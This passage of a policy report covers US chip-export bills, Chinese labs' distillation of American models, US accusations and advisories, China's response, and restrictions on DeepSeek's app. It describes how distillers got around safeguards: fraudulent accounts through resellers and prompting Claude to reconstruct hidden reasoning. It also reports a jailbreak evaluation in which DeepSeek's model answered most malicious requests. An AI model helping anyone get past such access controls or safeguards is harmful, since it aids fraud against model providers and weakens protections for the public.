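| Chip EQUIP Act | Keep chipmaking equipment from hostile countries out of US factories that receive public money |

The Remote Access Security Act is older than R1, so DeepSeek did not prompt it. The act would still matter after the November rule, because an administration can withdraw a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A link between DeepSeek and the Chip Security Act is plausible but weak. The inquiry into DeepSeek's purchases in Singapore drew attention to smuggling in early 2025, but Feith's evidence on smuggling was much newer and included the Supermicro case. The AI Overwatch Act addresses decisions like the H20 and H200 approvals,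 which DeepSeek did not cause.

The Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act were still pending on 4 December 2026 and would expire unless both houses passed them before the current Congress ended in early January. Republican representative Michael McCaul expected chip export legislation to win support from both parties in the next Congress, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration would tighten the controls itself if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. By then, shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips to China had stopped.

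## Did Chinese labs copy American models, and what did governments do about it?

Chinese companies trained models on the outputs of American ones, and some of their researchers published papers describing how. It is much less certain that DeepSeek made R1 this way. Some US officials consider the practice the main reason the gap between the two countries' models is small, but the US government has mostly responded with warnings and more proposals on chips. The measures that name DeepSeek mainly restrict its app and government use of its models.

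### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce them token by token. The term originally referred to a stricter method, in which the student also learns the probability the teacher assigned to every other possible token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they train on that. American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

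Distillation can take little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family using 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek had used about 3,700 times as much text to pretrain V3.

| Model | Parameters in use | Competition mathematics, percent | Graduate-level science, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
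| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

At o1's price in January 2025, $60 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens would have cost:

4,000 × $60 = $240,000

That is not much less than the $294,000 in chip time that DeepSeek reported for R1. The larger saving is in research, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experiments that failed. A team can also reuse a good answer to an expensive query as often as it likes, which a former Alibaba engineer described as the attraction, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

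Chip controls don't stop Chinese labs from collecting a teacher model's answers, because the teacher runs on chips in an American company's data centre and only text goes to China. The labs still need chips to train the student model on those answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls for this reason. That argument holds for the training, but not for collecting the answers, which takes hardly any computing power.

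### The case against DeepSeek in 2025

By 29 January 2025, David Sacks had said that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details of the evidence, and OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly still investigating. Sacks expected American companies to start blocking distillation within months, which he thought would slow down "copycat models".

In April the House Select Committee on China concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The most specific evidence came from OpenAI, which told the committee three things:

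- DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract the reasoning of its models.
- R1's phrasing and the structure of its reasoning resembled those of OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter training data.

The committee added that DeepSeek's staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases. Neither the committee nor OpenAI published the account records, so outsiders have to rely on the description from OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek.

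The resemblance in phrasing is weaker evidence than the accounts, because the web was full of ChatGPT's answers by 2024. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, took V3's tendency to identify itself as ChatGPT as a sign of very large-scale distillation in his testimony to the committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), but a model can also pick up that tendency from ordinary web pages.

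DeepSeek replied in September 2025, in documents released with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. Its researchers said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs, Scientific American reported. In the paper itself, they acknowledged that the web data used to train V3's base version could have unintentionally included text from OpenAI's or other companies' models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

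The reply is convincing about the most important step. R1-Zero learned to reason from a program that checked its answers, and OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so there was little of it to copy openly. But even if R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs, DeepSeek could still have used some. The reply also doesn't address the claim about grading and filtering. DeepSeek probably did collect outputs from OpenAI's models, but there is no good evidence that R1 depended on them.

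### What American companies reported in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the committee in a new memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report in The News. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work while training R1's successor. Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

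Anthropic published numbers 11 days later. It had found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it traced them to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers, understanding images |
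| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools over many steps |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces examples of reasoning even when a company hides its model's real reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

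Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic attributed the campaigns by matching network addresses and details of the requests. It traced some requests to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying data, and it competes with these companies and argues for tighter chip controls. But its description of DeepSeek's methods matches OpenAI's, and other companies had seen some of the same users on their own systems.

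DeepSeek was by far the smallest user of the three, although American politicians accuse it most often. Epoch AI assumed about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean MiniMax collected roughly 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion, less than half of what it had used to distil R1 into the Qwen models.

Chinese researchers have themselves described distilling American models, which is better evidence than accusations from competitors. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers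 show that the practice was ordinary in China, but the projects were small compared with the campaigns Anthropic reported.

### The advisory of September 2026

The US government took up the accusation in April 2026. In a memo covered by ASIS, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned of industrial-scale distillation by China and other foreign actors. That summer, he accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable.

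The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's test results support him. K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. This is plausible, but Chinese models have also done poorly on abstract puzzles, which no safety filter blocks. Moonshot may have put less work into hacking.

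On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies listed the models each company had used and the skills it had wanted to copy, but published no records that would let outsiders check the lists.

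According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But most of the 12 came out after R1's release in January 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1 under the same names, so it could have used the newer models for the updates, but not for the earlier versions that alarmed US officials.

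The release dates limit the claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last few weeks of K3's training. A company can make good use of a few weeks, as MiniMax showed when it switched to a new Claude model in one day, but K3's basic abilities must have come from earlier work.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. At o1's price, even 10 billion tokens would have cost $600,000, adding about 11 percent to the figure. The omitted cost would be much larger if it included what American companies spent building the models that produced the data, but no company includes its suppliers' research budgets in the cost of a training run.

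### How China responded

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. In July, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

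Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against actual theft, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

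The ministry is right that distillation is common and legal in itself. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. But the American complaint is more specific. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic says Chinese companies used fake accounts to get around its ban on access from China. The ministry's reply, as the Global Times reported it, did not address this allegation. DeepSeek's licence for R1 also explicitly allows others to distil it, which weakens the charge of a double standard.

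### How much of the small lag does distillation explain?

The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources had reasons to favour their own explanation, and none estimated how much distillation had contributed.

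The most careful outside estimate is Epoch AI's guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving in compute, but there is little evidence for it. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, they did as well on one mathematics test as they would have with hundreds of times more pretraining, but the gain on science questions was only several-fold. The open American model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth of the training text, but its developers also used methods other than distillation.

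DeepSeek's researchers put the benefit lower, at an implied three to six months of lag. At RAND's rate of progress, that is worth:

2^(3 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.3 to 2^(6 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.7 times as much compute

This is much less than several-fold. DeepSeek may benefit less than others, since Anthropic found that it used Claude far less than Moonshot or MiniMax did. A company that lost access to the outputs of American models would also find substitutes, such as those of other Chinese models.

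Mahmood sees evidence of distillation in the fact that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones for years. He thinks distillation would naturally produce such a steady lag, while independent research would be very unlikely to. The lag could also come from the advantages of going second or a steady gap in compute. Mahmood also told the committee that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

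The timing does not fit the official's claim well. The measured lag fell most between May and September 2024, but the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". The lag then stayed in roughly the same range through 2025, while distillation grew from what Mahmood thinks were a few thousand examples to millions of exchanges. If distillation were the main cause, the lag should have shrunk as distillation grew. Distillation may instead have kept Chinese companies from falling further behind as American companies sped up, which would fit both the timing and DeepSeek's estimate.

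Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert, also points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, in addition to distillation, to reason well in many settings. The Shanghai team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation probably shortens the Chinese lag by a few months, and by more at the companies that use it most.

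### What Washington did about distillation

The September advisory recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable, but it did not punish anyone. Honest customers could also receive altered answers, because distillers' requests go through the same resellers and can look harmless individually.

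Congress has tended to treat distillation as another reason to restrict chips. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China published a second investigation, which accused China of extracting capabilities from American developers through "industrial-scale fraud". Yet the bills recommended in the committee's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) deal with chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power. One of them, the SCALE Act, would tie chip exports to what China can produce itself. These bills could make it harder to train a model on the outputs of American models, but they would not stop anyone from querying American models to collect those outputs.

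### Restrictions on DeepSeek's app and on Chinese models

Governments moved much faster against DeepSeek's app than against distillation. The app sends user data to China, where the authorities can demand it from companies. The House committee's April 2025 report said DeepSeek's website was connected to infrastructure of China Mobile, although the amount of data that travels this way was unconfirmed. China Mobile is state-owned, and the US government classes it as a Chinese military company. The committee wanted to bar federal agencies from buying any Chinese AI model or using one on government devices.

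| Date | Who | Measure | Does it name DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Yes |
| January 2025 | Texas | Banned the app from state government devices | Yes, along with other Chinese apps |
| February 2025 | Taiwan and Australia | Banned DeepSeek from government systems | Yes |
| February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | Had new downloads suspended until April | Yes |
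| February 2025 | Members of the US House | Proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Yes |
| June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Yes |
| June 2025 | Members of both houses of Congress | Proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, to keep AI from China and other rival states out of federal agencies | No, it covers countries |
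| July 2025 | White House | Told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models | No, it covers Chinese models in general |
| December 2025 | US Congress, in the annual defence law | Told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems | Yes |

These measures are much easier to trace to DeepSeek than any of the chip rules. Most came within weeks of R1's release, and most name the company. Congress had already banned TikTok from government phones in 2022, but nobody had been asking for a ban on DeepSeek before its app became popular. The No Adversarial AI Act is less directly connected to DeepSeek because its ban covers whole countries, but the connection is plausible, since Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the House version two months after leading the committee's investigation of the company.

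The European and South Korean regulators had narrower concerns than Washington. They asked what data DeepSeek collected, where it sent the data and whether it had followed local law. South Korea let downloads resume after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms, which suggests the regulator was not trying to keep Chinese AI out.

Privacy is a good reason to restrict the app but not the open weights, because a company that runs the model on its own machines need not send anything to DeepSeek. The objections to the model itself concern security and censorship. CAISI's first evaluation under the instruction in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan was of DeepSeek. CAISI found that when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. It also found that DeepSeek's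 models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The restrictions did not stop the models from spreading. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. According to Chen and Li, in early September 2026 Chinese models led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for the 19th week in a row. That count leaves out the many customers who buy directly from American companies. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.
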